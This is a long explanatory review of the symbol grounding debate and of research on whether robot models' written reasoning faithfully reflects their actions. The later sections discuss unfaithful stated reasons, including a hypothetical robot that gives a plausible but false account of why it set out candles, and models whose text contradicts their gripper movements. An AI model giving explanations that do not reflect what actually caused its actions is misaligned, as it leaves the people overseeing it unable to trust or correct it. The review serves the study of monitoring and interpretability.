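In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols in a computer program can mean something to the program itself, and not only to the people who use it. He illustrated it with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from this dictionary alone. Each string of shapes it looks up leads only to more strings. English definitions can also be circular. "Red" may be defined as "the colour of blood",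 and "blood" as "a red liquid". A reader who has seen blood can connect these words to something outside the dictionary, which the system can't do.

The argument's two premises are that a symbolic program has access only to symbols and the rules for combining them, and that relations among symbols don't determine what any of them is about. If both are true, the symbols' meaning has to come from outside the program, and in practice it comes from people. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes such meaning as parasitic on the meanings in our heads.

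Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he relied on two kinds of internal representation. An iconic representation copies the pattern that an object makes on a sensor, and a categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. Together they ground a basic vocabulary, and other words get their meaning from combinations of those basic words. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes", and can then recognise one at first sight. Only the basic vocabulary therefore needs direct contact with the world.

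Some roboticists reject Harnad's framing of the problem. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, calls it ill-posed because it assumes that somebody designs a symbol system first and then attaches it to the world. The survey also discusses a paper in which Luc Steels declared the problem solved. In his experiments, robots invented words for the colours they saw through cameras and adjusted those words until the robots agreed on them. This shows that a machine can develop its own links between words and camera readings. A determined sceptic can still ask what makes the readings themselves about anything.

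Language models don't fit Harnad's description very well either. Nobody writes rules for their symbols, and they represent words as vectors whose positions reflect how people use the words. But a model trained only on text has had access only to words, so his second premise applies to it as much as to a theorem prover.

### Searle's man inside the robot

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that if a program's symbols lack a connection to the world, putting the program in a robot would not solve the problem.

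Searle's main thought experiment is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. A computer running a program does the same kind of work, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Retellings often merge this room with Harnad's dictionary. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, gives the man a Chinese dictionary instead of the rule book. The difference matters because the rule book already produces perfect answers, so better answers can't refute Searle's argument.

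According to the robot reply, Searle's Chinese room lacks only a body. If the computer had a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would be connected to things in the right way. Searle answered by imagining the man from the room inside the robot, still following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. When the camera faces a watering can, he gets one more unfamiliar shape and looks up what to do with it. His work is the same as before, so Searle saw no reason to think that the body had added any understanding. Searle also pointed out that people who make the robot reply give up the claim he was attacking, that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding.

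Searle assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the robot does. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that no single brain cell understands English either. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rule book and works outdoors, so that he contains the whole system and, Searle argues, still understands no Chinese. The two sides have never agreed about this case, because critics think the man could contain a second system whose understanding he doesn't share.

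Harnad instead replied that the man can do all the symbol manipulation but not the work of a sensor, which has to react physically to light or pressure. If grounding depends partly on such processes, the man isn't doing everything the robot does, and his ignorance doesn't show that the robot lacks understanding. This reply applies only weakly to today's robots, because their cameras turn light into numbers almost immediately, and the man could in principle do all the later calculations by hand.

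Searle's argument is about understanding. Even if he is right, whether a particular Chinese character appears could depend reliably on whether a watering can is present, without the man knowing it. Whether that is enough for the character to refer to watering cans is a separate question.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, exchange messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself.

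Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has only the expressions, so by this definition it cannot learn their meaning. Bender and Koller also predict that it would get caught if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. It would not know what a coconut is or which objects could serve as parts, so its answer would be useless.

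Bender and Koller's prediction has held up badly for questions in words. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version of the story, the octopus is therefore never detected, and they ask whether its messages have any meaning of their own. A supporter of Bender and Koller can still say no, but the argument then rests on an intuition about the octopus and is no longer supported by language models' performance.

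The best reply to the intuition is that text contains more information about the world than the story suggests. People usually describe events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". They also mention related things close together and use the words for similar colours in similar ways. These patterns exist because people were describing something. An octopus that learned them would learn a good deal about how things on the islands are arranged, even if it never saw them.

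### Thinking without senses

Philosophers had argued about thought without senses long before computers. In the eleventh century Avicenna imagined a man created floating in empty space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, who would still be aware that he existed. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, draws on this history to challenge a common argument about language models:

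1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, mainly attacks the second step. He asks the reader to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental images. It might start by judging that one plus one is two, then go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable. Chalmers treats conceivable things as possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, so he looks for such a reason.

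Some theories hold that all thought consists partly of sensory images, relations to the environment, or bodily movement. Chalmers accepts a weak version of each theory and rejects the strong one. For example, the concept "red" probably depends on seeing, but there is no obvious reason why "two" should. Even if every human concept turned out to have a sensory basis, a machine might be built differently.

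A pure thinker, one without senses, would be seriously limited in what it could think about. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and probably not "walking" or "dancing". It could think of space as a mathematical structure, but perhaps not as people experience it. It could not think of an object as "that one", because it would have no objects in view. It also could not think about a particular person, such as Barack Obama, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him.

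Language would remove some of these limits. Chalmers gives the being the ability to read and write, which makes it more like a language model. Obama's existence led people to write "Obama", and the being reads what they wrote, so a causal chain now connects the man to its thoughts. Most people are connected to him in much the same way. The being would still only partly understand "red" and "walking", just as a scientist who knew all the physics of colour but had lived in a black-and-white room might only partly understand "red".

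Someone who believes that thought requires senses can reject the case at its first step. They may say they can imagine a machine producing correct proofs but can't imagine it thinking. Chalmers presents the case as a challenge to opponents rather than a decisive proof. He argues only that a lack of senses is a poor reason to deny that language models think, and doesn't claim that they do.

He therefore expects a model that learns from images and a model that gets the same information as text to do equally well on tasks in words, if both are powerful enough. Researchers could test this. In support, he notes that the versions of GPT-4 with and without images had very similar scores on law exams and other standard tests. But it is hard to give both models the same information, because nobody writes out everything in a photograph of a kitchen. In practice, a model with a camera may learn things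 that a text model doesn't.

### Five things that "grounding" can mean

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that much of the disagreement comes from using the word "grounding" for several relations. They call Harnad's question, applied to neural networks, the "vector grounding problem": how can a vector be about something in the world if the network has only ever related it to other vectors? They distinguish five kinds of grounding, which the example of a watering can helps illustrate.

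| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and a thing in the world | "watering can" picks out actual watering cans |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensations or movements | the word calls up the look of the spout and the weight of the can |
| Relational | a word and other words | a watering can is a container for watering plants |
| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations | both people mean the green can by the door |
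| Epistemic | a word and stored information | a database entry gives the can's capacity |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds, including the sensorimotor grounding Harnad proposed, connect representations with other representations. An internal image of a spout still needs something that makes it an image of a spout. Likewise, Moravec's simulated kitchen represents a real one only if something, such as the robot's sensors, connects the two.

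Their counterpart to the octopus is an imaginary implant, called a sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, so its sensorimotor grounding would be excellent. But it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does. So if recorded text can't provide reference because the model never touched anything, recorded sensation can't provide it for the same reason.

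So what does reference require? Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from philosophical theories of mental representation:

- The state must carry information about the thing through some chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire.
- Learning or evolution must have given the state the job of carrying this information, so that it can be wrong. Smoke has no such job and can't be mistaken. Some brain cells evolved to detect edges, and if one of them responds when there is no edge, it has made an error.

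They think text can meet the condition about information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to somebody who worked with it. A language model trained on human writing is another link in that chain.

The condition about error is harder to meet. Predicting the next word isn't enough, because success depends only on which word comes next in the text. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training, a better candidate. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. If the people prefer true answers, the state of the world partly determines which answers earn a reward. The model then has the function of saying true things, and a false answer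 is a failure by a standard outside language.

Matching the world's structure would not be enough to establish what words refer to. Language models arrange colour words much as colours are arranged. Given a few colour names with their numerical codes, GPT-3 could work out codes for other names. But if the names on a circle of red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet all moved one place along, "red" would stand for orange and "orange" for yellow, while each name kept the same neighbours. A system that knew only the relations between the names could not tell the two versions apart.

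On this account, the robot's body in Google's SayCan did nothing to connect the language model's words to the world, because nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded. In another experiment, a simulated agent exploring a virtual room heard that an unfamiliar object was "a dax", and later got a reward if it picked up the dax when told to. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that "dax" refers to something for this agent, at least in its virtual world. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

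The argument from human feedback seems the weakest part. Raters reward what they believe or like, so a critic could say that the model's function is to please them and that truth is a side effect. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that representations can be wrong most of the time, as when a nervous animal keeps reacting to predators that aren't there. That explains how an unreliable model could still represent the world, but it doesn't show whether training gave the model the function of representing the world or of pleasing raters. The objection is weaker when the outcome of an action determines the reward, as it does for a controller that practises grasping. The case for reference may therefore be stronger for robots than for chatbots, provided that the outcomes change the network.

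### What Harnad makes of ChatGPT

Harnad returned to the question in *Language Writ Large* (2024), which he wrote as a dialogue with GPT-4. He distinguishes direct grounding, through senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words that already have meaning. He also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. To pass T2, a machine only has to be indistinguishable from a person in its use of words. To pass T3, it also has to act in the world as a person can, and its actions have to fit its words, so it would have to fetch a watering can if asked for one.

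Harnad denies that ChatGPT understands, because it has no direct grounding, but he admits that its abilities surprised him. He suspects that regularities in language, which become useful only with an enormous amount of text, partly make up for the missing grounding.

Harnad agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that people learn most words from other words. A person who reads about uranium already knows from experience what "metal" and "heavy" mean, and Harnad thinks every speaker needs some words learned this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is enough that other people have learned words from experience. Testing a model's answers could not easily settle the disagreement, since both sides accept that a model without such experience might answer very well.

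### Comparing human and machine ratings of words

Experiments can at least show what a system learns from text and what it misses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, emotional arousal and size. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced each word through six senses, including touch and the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five parts of the body. Each model rated the words four times with nearly the same instructions.

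The models' ratings matched people's well on most general qualities and much less well on senses and movement. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. The last two were among its better results for senses and movement.

The researchers also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, they found no evidence that the model did worse. All six such results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

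This is a fairly easy standard for a model to meet. Suppose each person's ratings consist of the shared opinion plus an equal amount of personal variation. Then the expected correlations are

between two people: 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

between one person and a model that gives the shared opinion: 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71.

A model could therefore agree with people more than people agree with each other, simply because it has no quirks of its own. This makes the failures on senses and movement more striking.

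Training on images may help. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved on their text-only predecessors mostly for qualities related to vision. How strongly a quality was linked with vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and 26% for Google's. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images can't be the only way to get such results.

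The models first replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word. The ratings therefore measure knowledge of what people report. A model could get perfect scores by learning from text how people describe flowers, and Harnad would still say that its word "flower" had no direct grounding. Low scores are more informative because they show that these models had not learned some ordinary facts about bodies. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely write such facts down, or that learning them may require a body. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The models were also from 2023, so the gap may be smaller now.

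### Colour words without sight

People blind from birth know a lot about how colours relate to each other, which we would not expect if understanding colour words required sight. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, know that colours form a circle, and can reason about why things have the colours they do.

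Sighted people tend to judge that red is heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found a weaker form of the same tendency in people who had been blind from an early age. People seem to learn part of this association through language, and seeing colours probably strengthens it.

Other studies found clearer gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them. In another experiment, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that agreement about colour is better for natural things, such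 as bananas, and for objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than for other manufactured objects. A blind person can learn from a conversation why stop signs are red, but there may be no reason for a mug's colour.

These results are good evidence that people can know a lot about a subject without the sense most others use to learn about it. They are much weaker evidence about language models, because blind people still have other senses. A blind person can touch a banana, feel the warmth of the sun and ask a friend whether two shirts match. In Harnad's terms, blind people have a large base of directly grounded words from which to learn "red". Chalmers makes a similar point about Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child but kept touch, taste, smell and the feeling of her own body. He knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, and doubts that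 such a person could develop the ability to think. Studies of people can therefore show that no particular sense is necessary, but not what happens without any senses at all.

### Sentences and arm movements

Many psychologists have argued that people understand a sentence about an action partly by simulating the action with their own motor system. A well-known piece of evidence was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants read sentences and indicated that each one made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their body. They responded faster when their movement matched the one described, such as moving towards themselves after reading "Art handed you the pen". With 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or nearly 9% of the average response time of about 1.8 seconds.

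Researchers in 18 laboratories, including Glenberg and Kaschak, later repeated a version of the experiment. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, analysed 1,278 participants and published their methods and criteria in advance. Participants heard a sentence while holding down a key, and released it to make their response. For the 903 people in the laboratories that tested native English speakers, the average times before releasing the key were:

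| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| "Art handed you the pen" | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| "You handed Art the pen" | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

Matching the movement to the sentence made responses 1 millisecond faster in the first row and 1 millisecond slower in the second, so the total effect was zero. No laboratory found a reliable effect. The average was uncertain by about half a percent either way, well below the 2.5% the researchers had chosen beforehand as the smallest interesting effect.

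Supporters of the effect have looked for explanations. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* points out that results within most laboratories had two peaks, as if matching helped some people and hindered others. Researchers could check this by retesting the same people, who should each show the same pattern again if the two groups exist. The paper also notes that the procedure was complicated, because the required direction could change with every sentence. *Sentence-based mental simulations* raises a different difficulty, which is that even a real effect might come from single phrases such as "to you" and not from understanding the whole sentence.

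Morey and colleagues warn against concluding that the motor system plays no part in language. Their result removes one line of evidence, but brain scans and other kinds of experiment still show motor activity when people process words about actions. Xu and colleagues also cite findings that damage to the motor cortex makes such words harder to process. This is stronger evidence because it suggests that the motor cortex helps people process the words. Either outcome would have settled little about machines, however. People might use their motor system to understand "hand me the pen" simply because they have one, and a machine might understand it by other means.

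### Four things a body could supply

"Needing a body" combines at least four needs, and other equipment can meet some of them.

| What a body could supply | Camera | Simulator | Laboratory instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | yes, to visible things | to simulated things, or to real ones if sensors keep it up to date | yes, to whatever it measures |
| Tests of causes by intervening | no, if it only watches | yes, under the simulator's own rules | yes, if the reasoner controls the experiment |
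| A location and viewpoint | yes | yes, in a simulated place | a location, but hardly a viewpoint |
| Correction by failure | yes, when a prediction about the scene is wrong | yes, but only as accurate as the simulator | yes, when a predicted measurement is wrong |

A system can connect words to what they refer to without having a body. A fixed camera can connect "watering can" to the can on the shelf, and a spectrometer can connect "infrared" to infrared light, which people cannot see. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human writing already provides an indirect connection, while Harnad argues that the reasoner needs sensors of its own. Harnad's T3 test also requires the reasoner to act.

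Intervening is more demanding, because watching can give the wrong answer about causes. Suppose a camera records 100 house plants, half of them in dry soil and half in moist soil. The owner waters 40 of the dry plants and 10 of the moist ones. A dry plant wilts 50% of the time with water and 90% without it, and a moist plant wilts 10% of the time either way. The camera then records

watered plants: (40 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1) / 50 = 42% wilt

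other plants: (10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1) / 50 = 26% wilt.

Watering helps the plants, but it seems to do harm because the owner mostly waters those already in trouble. A reasoner that could choose plants at random would water about 25 of each kind. On average, 30% of the watered plants would wilt, compared with 50% of the others. The reasoner would need control of a few valves to do this, but not arms. It could also read about someone else's experiment, if someone had done the right one. A simulator would let it try far more cases, but could not show that the simulator's rules about plants were wrong.

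A location and viewpoint determine what words like "here", "left" and "that one" refer to. A camera provides both, and sometimes a single number helps. In Anthropic's tests, language models could steer a robot dog more easily once they had its compass heading. Text can provide only the writer's viewpoint. If somebody writes "that person looks hungry", a model can reply about "that person", but it relies on the writer to know who that is. An automated chemistry laboratory tracks which sample is in which tube and rarely needs left and right.

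Failure corrects a reasoner only if something detects the failure and the reasoner changes as a result. SayCan's language model did not change in response to failure. Even without a robot, camera footage can correct a model that predicts the next frame of a video, and a program can check a mathematical proof and reject it.

An automated laboratory with pumps, heaters and sensors could supply most of what the table lists. It arguably has a body, since it senses and acts, though that body is unlike any animal's. Such a system could learn a lot about chemicals without learning what it is like to carry something heavy up the stairs. Chalmers's limits on "walking" and "dancing" would still apply to it, and the models in Xu and colleagues' study also did badly on movement. For these words, a body that moves through the world is hard to replace, though a simulated one comes closest.

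## Can people tell why a combined system moved as it did?

Moravec expected people to be able to ask their robots for reasons. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he imagined somebody asking a third-generation robot why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself. In what Moravec called an honest reply, it says that it put the candles there because its owner likes candlelit dinners, and that it likes to please its owner.

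The reply is true only if the owner likes candlelit dinners and the robot set out the candles for that reason. The robot could easily be wrong about the cause. Suppose rewards last winter left it with a habit of setting out candles at seven o'clock. When somebody asks why, it searches its simulation for a fact that fits, finds the owner's taste, and gives the same answer, word for word, as it would if that taste were the cause. An engineer could test the answer by changing only the entry for the owner's taste to "hates candles". If the candles still appear at seven, the stated reason wasn't the cause.

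Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. A robot might work better after writing a paragraph of reasoning even if the paragraph doesn't describe how the robot chose its movements.

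### What each link shows an observer

How much people can read depends on how engineers have joined the reasoner to the controller.

| Link | What people can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | the steps, and often reasons for them | whether those reasons caused the movement |
| Call to a controller | what the reasoner requested, and when | why it made the request, and how the controller chose the movement |
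| Internal vectors, as in Helix | only numbers without an agreed meaning | what the reasoner requested, and why |
| Motor commands from one network, as in RT-2 | the movement itself | everything that led to it |

The call is the most dependable record because it is the instruction the controller received. If the log contains "grasp the watering can", the reasoner sent that instruction. But if the hand then closes on the spout, people can't tell why from the log.

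With models that predict video, such as DreamZero, people can also watch the predicted frames. DreamZero's arm usually carried out even its mistaken predictions, so the frames are a good guide to what the robot is about to do, though they don't show why.

### Writing reasons before moving

In 2024 Zawalski and colleagues introduced embodied chain of thought, which trains a VLA to reason step by step in text before it acts. They argued that people could then inspect the plan and correct it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such corrections. Researchers used a person's feedback to rewrite the robot's reasoning once per attempt, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. This was early evidence that the text could affect the movement.

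Several later models also write out their reasoning before they act. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, writes its thoughts in ordinary language. DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters, writes a short paragraph before every chunk of ten movements, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a reason before they plan a car's path. Among other successors, CoT-VLA predicts images of the future instead of writing, and Fast-in-Slow passes internal numbers from a slow system to a fast one, so people cannot correct its reasoning by editing a sentence.

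Moravec's robot composes its explanation after the event. These models write theirs first and use it as an input when they compute the movement, so the explanation can affect the movement. But it doesn't have to, because the model also has the camera image and the instruction and may be able to work out the movement from those alone.

### Editing the reason

To test whether a model's written reasoning affects its movement, researchers change the text after the model writes it, keep the image and instruction the same, and see whether the movement changes. Trinh and colleagues ran this test on DeepThinkVLA using the simulated LIBERO tasks.

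One instruction was "turn on the stove". The model wrote that the stove's knob needed turning, and ended with "Turn the knob on the stove." Software then replaced "stove" with "cream cheese" throughout the reasoning, which now described a knob on the cream cheese. The image still showed the stove, and the instruction was still to turn it on. The robot went for the cream cheese and ran out of time without touching the stove's knob.

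The researchers looked closely at five attempts at this task, each with a replacement in the text. In two of them the replacement was cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot failed. In the other three the replacements were a basket, a moka pot and milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove as usual. Five attempts can only suggest a pattern, but the model seems to have ignored the text when the object it named wasn't in the scene.

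Trinh and colleagues ran the full test on ten tasks that share one scene, so only language can tell the robot which task to do. They also edited the instruction. Success always means completing the original task, and each row covers 600 attempts:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | the model's own | 97.3% |
| correct | wrong objects swapped in | 76.5% |
| wrong objects swapped in | the model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
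| wrong objects swapped in | what the model writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Editing only the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 percentage points, so the text did influence the movement. The last two rows are stronger evidence. With the same wrong instruction, supplying the right reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved. But success was still 38.0 points below normal. The researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points, so the reasoning influenced the decision less than they expected. Part of the gap may come from their method, since the software that inserts the text also duplicates the markers around it, and they did not measure how this affects success.

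Foutter and colleagues set a much stricter standard for faithfulness. Simplified to a single written reason, it is

P(movement | image, do(reason = r)) = P(movement | r)

where "do" means that somebody has set the reason to r. The image may influence the movement only through the reason. If an engineer changes a car's written decision from keeping its lane to turning right, the car has to turn right, whatever the cameras show. DeepThinkVLA clearly fails, because it still did the original task in 76.5% of attempts after its reasoning had changed.

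This standard seems too strict for a robot hand. No sentence gives a knob's position to the millimetre, so the robot also has to use the image. It is more reasonable to require that the written reason determine what the robot does, and to let the image guide how it carries out the action.

### Conflicting results from the same model

In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), Karnik, Lee and colleagues also edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning and found almost no effect on success. With its own reasoning, the model succeeded in 86% of 100 attempts. Reversing its claims about objects, positions, its grip or the next action gave success rates between 87% and 91%. Replacing the text with gibberish gave 90%, and removing it gave 91%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

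The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. In an earlier round of tests, Trinh and colleagues found that swapping objects cost 19.3 points on the ten tasks where only language determines the goal, but 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points on LIBERO's other three sets. The average is

(19.3 + 6.2 + 4.7 + 3.2) / 4 ≈ 8 points,

which a test of 100 attempts is barely large enough to detect. The two teams also changed the text in different ways. Of the corruptions that Trinh and colleagues compared, swapping object names did the most damage, more than random words did. DeepThinkVLA may therefore use its reasoning mainly as a hint about which object to handle, and do without it when the image and the instruction are enough.

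The model's text is a poor guide to what the gripper does next. Karnik and colleagues collected every passage in which the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, then measured the gripper over the next ten movements. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because a robot can write "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still moving toward the bowl. The reversals are harder to explain this way. After the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

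Making the reasoning text more accurate did not raise the robot's success rate either. Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to detect when DeepThinkVLA's reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better wording. Claims about whether the robot was holding something went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%, as judged by Claude Opus 5, but the success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The new wording did change what the robot did, since it turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

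Other robot models depend on their text far more. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which researchers paired its reasoning with an instruction for a different task. The robot did the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the one in the instruction. People therefore have to test whether each VLA's written reasons are faithful, preferably on the kind of task the model will do.

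### Reasons for braking

Karnik and colleagues got a clearer result from Alpamayo 1.5, which drives simulated cars. In one scene, the car was about to turn left, and the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. The researchers replaced this with a reason to stop, that the left-turn arrow was yellow, and the model then planned a path that slowed the car down. The average distance between the best planned path and the correct one fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02.

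They then used their steering method on the model's reasoning throughout whole drives. The share of correct reasons rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 clips the researchers had picked because the unaided model drove badly on them, collisions fell from 46 to 32. Only the text had changed, so it must have affected the driving, but a second try at a bad drive often goes better by chance. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, not a significant change.

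Even when the text affects the driving, better driving doesn't always come from better reasons. Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each reason fitted the scene. The later version often planned a better path even when its reason was no better, and sometimes when its reason was worse. Reinforcement learning had rewarded good paths, and it evidently improved them partly in ways that did not depend on the text.

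Foutter and colleagues therefore trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check that the parts of an explanation fit together. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the description should mention the tree, the justification should follow from it, and the path should go round it. Rewarding a model for this consistency made it 1.6 times as responsive to unusual changes in a scene as a leading model. Such changes also test the stated reason. If a car changes lanes because of a tree, it should drive straight on after someone edits the tree out of the image.

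Consistency cannot prove that a reason is faithful, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could compute its path in some other way and still write an explanation that fits. Moravec's robot might do the same if its owner likes candlelit dinners but the robot provides the candles out of habit. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a more practical remedy for the mismatch between plan and outcome, in which the robot keeps its written plan fixed, considers several possible movements and chooses one that follows the plan. This makes the plan a better guide to what will happen, even if it doesn't reveal why the model wrote it.

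### Looking for reasons inside the network

Researchers can also look for causes in a network's internal activations, though this is fairly new for robots. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the developers of several well-known systems, including RT-1, published no analysis of the systems' internal representations.

Much of this work assumes that a vector of activations is roughly a sum of simpler parts:

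h ≈ a₁ · d₁ + a₂ · d₂ + a₃ · d₃ + …

Here h is the vector, each d is a fixed direction, or feature, that may stand for something recognisable, such as "move up", and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns many such features, only a few of which are active at any moment. People then try to name a feature by looking at the recordings in which it is strongest.

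To test a name, researchers add some of the direction while the robot is working:

new h = h + α · d

If d really represents upward movement, a positive α should raise the arm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) introduced what they call the first framework for steering VLAs this way. They changed the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and of π0 on a physical arm, without retraining either model. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers have used such vectors to change a robot's speed and height. They have also read more abstract information from OpenVLA's activations, such as the relative positions of objects.

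*RoboIRS* (2026) summarises a study that used sparse autoencoders to separate general movement features, which recur across tasks, from features that seem to be memories of particular training recordings. The general features are much more useful for explaining a robot's movements. If a robot reaches left because a general "reach left" feature is active, people can expect similar behaviour elsewhere, but not if it is replaying one recording.

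Averaging a VLA's vectors, a common shortcut, can also destroy relevant information. A VLA has a separate vector for each piece of image, word or joint reading. If a feature is 1 at the vector for the left hand and −1 at the vector for the right, the average is 0 and the difference between the hands is lost. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging removed information essential to the movement, although the autoencoder still reproduced the averaged activations well. The paper adds that researchers had hardly studied how the parts of a VLA that generate movements process language.

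Successful steering shows that a feature can raise the arm, but the arm may have risen for another reason on a given occasion. To explain a particular movement, researchers would have to remove the feature in the same situation and check whether the movement disappears. The features they can read so far are mostly about speed, height and position. Nobody has found a feature for a reason such as the owner's liking for candlelit dinners, and a VLA that only sets tables may not contain one.

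### The bin that was out of the way

A model's stated reason for an action can be readable and faithful but still false. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a physical robot dog using camera images with a crosshair drawn at the centre. In one test, a small bin stood directly in front of the robot. The model recognised the bin but wrote that, because it was to the left of the crosshair, it was out of the way and the robot could safely continue. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

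The explanation is unusually clear, and it identifies a mistake that makes sense geometrically. A crosshair marks a line, but a robot has width. Suppose the robot is 30 cm wide and the bin 20 cm wide. The robot clears the bin only if their centres are at least

15 + 10 = 25 cm

apart sideways. A bin whose centre is 10 cm to the left, seen from a metre away, appears about 6 degrees left of the crosshair and is still in the way.

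The stated reason was probably faithful too, since the robot did what the reason implied. Berman and colleagues could have confirmed this by replacing "to the left" with "directly ahead" and checking whether the model still sent the command to walk, but they did not run that test. If the reason was faithful, anyone reading the text would have known what the robot was about to do, but not that it was about to hit something, unless they could also see the bin. Other models in the study wrote that they were getting closer to a table while walking away from it.

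Such errors are common in the VLAs that Karnik and colleagues studied. Their judge marked 24.1% of Alpamayo's reasons and 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's as wrong. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built their data from scenes in which the model had contradicted itself.

### GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

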